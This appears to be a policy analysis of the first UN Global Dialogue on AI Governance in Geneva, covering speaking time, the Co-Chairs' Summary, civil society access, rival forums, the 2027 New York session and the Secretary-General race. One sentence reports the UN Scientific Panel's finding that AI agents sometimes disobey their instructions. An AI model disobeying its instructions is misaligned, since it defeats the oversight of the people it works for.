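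The organisers set aside two hours for government speeches on the first day and another 90 minutes on the second, when ministers resumed the speakers' list, according to the transcript of the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. If all 163 delegations had spoken, each would have had about 77 seconds. Officials could also speak in the thematic discussions, but they had to sign up in advance, which left little room for replies. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation had warned against two days of scripted national statements, and much of the session came close to that.

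More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations attended, according to CADE. The co-chairs put total attendance at 2,200 shortly afterwards, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), while the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counted over 4,200 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The higher figure may include people who registered but did not come. Far more countries attended than the 90 that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, though attending a meeting commits a government to even less than signing a voluntary text.

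### Who spoke for the leading AI powers

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue, and "peripheral" is more accurate. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU and warned against a race to the bottom. The joint statement of the G77 and China represented China's position.

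Business groups submitted a statement mostly about spreading AI. In AFICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), they asked for policies to help close gaps in infrastructure and skills and widen access to computing power and data.

The leading developers gave more attention to smaller meetings. Three weeks before the Dialogue, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral joined G7 leaders for a working lunch in Évian, France. In September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Company leaders are evidently willing to come to the UN, but a meeting of the 15-member Council gives them more time with powerful governments than a session with 163 delegations.

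### The Co-Chairs' Summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the session. The UN Innovation Network reproduces the four areas in which they saw convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development but also has wide-ranging effects on society, and countries need the capacity to use and shape it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
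- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four areas mentions frontier AI, testing before release, risk thresholds or the duties of developers. Yet the UN Scientific Panel had just told the same meeting that AI agents sometimes disobey their instructions and that companies largely design their own safety tests. In a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the discussion on safe AI, recalled that Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

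The co-chairs may simply have reported accurately that governments did not agree on these subjects. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports that governments often called for some coordination of rules in their national statements but said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

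The same post raises doubts about the third area of convergence. The statements of the G77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights, while those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly did. The omission does not show opposition, since the speeches were short and all these countries had let the Global Digital Compact, which includes commitments on human rights, pass by consensus. Uruguay had also spoken for the G77 earlier in the year, so the bloc's statement did not reflect everything its members thought. But the co-chairs had to generalise from speeches that emphasised different things, and no government had to confirm that their generalisations were correct.

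### Why the session ended with a summary

States had decided in resolution 79/325 that the co-chairs would write a summary. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the Panel and the Dialogue as "deliberately cautious" and designed to withstand competition over AI. A summary suits that aim because no government can block it. Negotiating a text would have required months of preparation, as it had for the Global Digital Compact, which went through five drafts. It would also have given the United States a chance to demand a vote.

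The split vote on Russia's draft resolution in November suggests that this caution was justified. States that were willing to accept a summary as someone else's account became much more careful when they had to endorse the wording themselves.

However, a summary leaves the next co-chairs with little negotiated wording from Geneva to build on in 2027, when they will need agreement from governments.

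### Access and speaking time

Five civil society coalitions broadly welcomed the meeting in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) and praised the co-chairs for bringing in different groups. But they said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and that there were few chances to engage directly with governments.

Many of their requests were practical. They wanted the UN to help participants obtain visas, especially those from developing countries, and to confirm speakers' places clearly. They also asked for at least two weeks' notice of any change to a panel's format, and for a way for people to contribute if they could not travel or were not called on to speak. An organisation from a poor country may spend much of its annual travel budget on a meeting and then not get to speak. Chatham House had warned a year earlier that meeting in Geneva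 and New York could create barriers of cost, travel and visas.

The coalitions also asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on certain kinds of AI, including mass biometric surveillance and systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They wanted the Dialogue to lay the basis for binding accountability standards. The four areas of convergence include neither request. The co-chairs could hardly report agreement on bans that many governments had not discussed. Civil society groups sent more written submissions than any other group, but they could influence the range of subjects much more easily than the conclusions.

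### Is talk without decisions a waste of effort?

Aneja and Gupta argue against a meeting that only discusses. They say researchers, affected communities and civil society groups had already documented many of the harms under discussion, so governments mainly need to act on this evidence rather than create more places to talk about it. They want the Dialogue to separate subjects that still need debate from harms that are already well understood, and to set clear expectations for how companies and governments should address those harms.

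Supporters think states have to build a working forum before they can use it for hard decisions. The first cycle set up a universal process, tested its format and found areas of broad agreement, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised in July, several participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance. Others found the Dialogue abstract.

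PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a reason for patience. In 1953, a nuclear inspection agency seemed politically impossible because the United States and the Soviet Union held most of the nuclear capability. The IAEA began work four years later, after both had decided that seeing what the other was doing was better than not knowing. This precedent gives the Dialogue only limited support, because it depended mainly on the two rivals changing their minds, and a large meeting does not necessarily cause that. The United States and China agreed bilaterally in September 2026 to discuss AI risks.

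The record up to early December favours the sceptics on frontier AI. Within five months of the Dialogue, governments acting outside it issued the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris Call and met in Bridgetown. All three initiatives dealt more directly with severe risks than the four areas of convergence do. The Geneva discussions may have helped some of these governments to find each other, but the AI incidents of that summer are a simpler explanation for their urgency.

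However, these initiatives also weaken the criticism that the Dialogue uses up scarce diplomatic effort, because governments that wanted to move faster still did so. The criticism is more convincing for small states, whose few diplomats cannot follow every initiative.

There is little evidence of growing trust either, given the November dispute over who should review the Dialogue's first year. Supporters could fairly answer that five months is too short to judge whether a habit of cooperation is forming. The prediction can still be tested at the second session, where governments have to produce something together.

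*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced several projects at the first session, including a pledge on child safety, a network for capacity-building and a Global Fund for AI. States had cut such a fund from the Global Digital Compact two years earlier. The projects were the Secretary-General's initiatives rather than decisions by the governments present, so they will need separate support and money.

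UN agencies also presented an expanded AI Resource Hub, an online guide to the UN's work that could help a ministry find training without contacting dozens of agencies. The agencies had found 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 involved more than one body. This shows that the UN has its own coordination problem, which it can reduce without waiting for member states to agree on AI governance.

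### Do the UN meetings and the AI summits divide the work?

Since the Paris and New Delhi summits turned towards access, the AI summits and the UN meetings have focused on much the same subject. Neither has a standing group of governments working on limits for frontier AI.

The UN and the AI summits still have different strengths, so a sensible division would be for states to agree at the UN on what they need, and for summit hosts to obtain money and promises from the companies and investors they attract. The organisers of the Dialogue held a session on how the various AI forums could complement each other, and the five civil society coalitions asked for stronger links with the summit series. But no government or official is responsible for passing requests from one set of meetings to the other.

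Both also compete with many other meetings. The table, based on Tanner and colleagues, covers about five weeks of 2026.

| Dates | Meeting | Place | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | Évian | Lunch with AI executives, declaration on protecting minors |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit | Washington | American-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains |
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue | Geneva | Four themes, Panel's report |
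| 6–10 July | World Summit on the Information Society Forum | Geneva | Digital development |
| 7–10 July | AI for Good Global Summit | Geneva | Testing, AI agents, deepfakes |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference | Shanghai | Founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization |

Holding three meetings in Geneva in the same week saved on flights, but the meetings overlapped. Officials from small countries have to choose which to miss because their countries, unlike large ones, can't send a separate team to each.

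The American and Chinese initiatives may draw more attention away from the UN than the AI summits do, because they offer access to technology. At the Pax Silica summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found China's organisation. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. Costa Rica, which had helped to lead the negotiations on resolution 79/325, also joined. Neither was abandoning the UN, since a small country that needs chips or models has good reason to join every group that might provide them. But each new membership adds more meetings to attend.

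### New York, May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. On 16 October the General Assembly's president appointed the session's co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, so Cha's government has experience with both kinds of meeting.

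Meeting in New York will be cheaper for some small states, since almost every UN member has a mission there. But diplomats at a small mission cover many subjects, from fisheries to peacekeeping, and few are AI specialists. Experts from their capitals would still need flights and American visas, and might then have to make a second trip, to Switzerland in June.

The seven weeks between the two meetings give Swiss officials enough time to add a sentence from New York to the Geneva summit's declaration, but not to build a programme around it. To benefit from the short gap, the two organising teams would have to agree before May on which subjects to carry over. Otherwise, governments could use each meeting as an excuse to avoid a difficult subject at the other, postponing it in New York because Geneva is coming and leaving it out in Geneva because the UN is handling it.

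The co-chairs will have to seek "common understandings" that governments accept, which is much harder than writing a summary. Child safety is the most likely subject, because it is in the Co-Chairs' Summary and G7 leaders adopted a declaration on it in June. An agreement on age-appropriate chatbots could help many families, but it would not affect whether a company releases a model that can break into secure networks.

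For frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident is probably the most achievable step. Bengio asked the Security Council for one in September, along with a shared way to report incidents, and Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying them. The United States would have less reason to object to a definition, because it would not limit any model. The United States also already plans to exchange information about incidents with China.

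Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A convention already prohibits states from developing these weapons, so few governments would openly oppose the principle. Amodei also wanted to verify that models cannot help with such work, but governments would find it harder to agree on how to do this.

A good result in New York matters more because the Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, as participants in the July discussion noted. Ending with a second summary and no agreement would give opponents an argument for ending the Dialogue when states review the Global Digital Compact.

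### The next Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. Eight candidates were under consideration, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

The Security Council recommends a candidate for secretary-general to the General Assembly. The recommendation needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the head of UNCTAD, led the tenth informal poll on 30 November with 11 votes to 4, but two permanent members opposed her, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana each received eight votes in favour. Massoud (2026)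 points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree.

This gives the United States a kind of influence over the UN's work on AI that it lacks in the General Assembly. It could not stop the Assembly from appointing the Scientific Panel, but it can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. Wars and the UN's finances surely weigh more heavily in that decision than AI does.

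Guterres's departure should have little direct effect on the New York session, because the Assembly's president has already appointed the co-chairs and states set the themes by resolution. It matters much more for projects that depend on him personally, such as the Global Fund for AI and his proposed framework for managing AI risks, because his successor has no duty to spend time on either.

At least two candidates raised AI in their dialogues with member states in August, but only in general terms. Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness its opportunities, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). Grynspan would bring experience of the development side of AI from UNCTAD, which works on the digital gap between rich and poor countries. Nusseibeh's country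 is due to host the 2028 AI summit, which could make it easier to coordinate UN meetings and the AI summits but might also raise questions about her neutrality between them.

The next Secretary-General will have about four months in office before the New York session. A Secretary-General can telephone a reluctant head of government or find donors to pay for small delegations more easily than the co-chairs can. If the Security Council is still deadlocked over the appointment in January, the co-chairs may have to prepare the session without that help.
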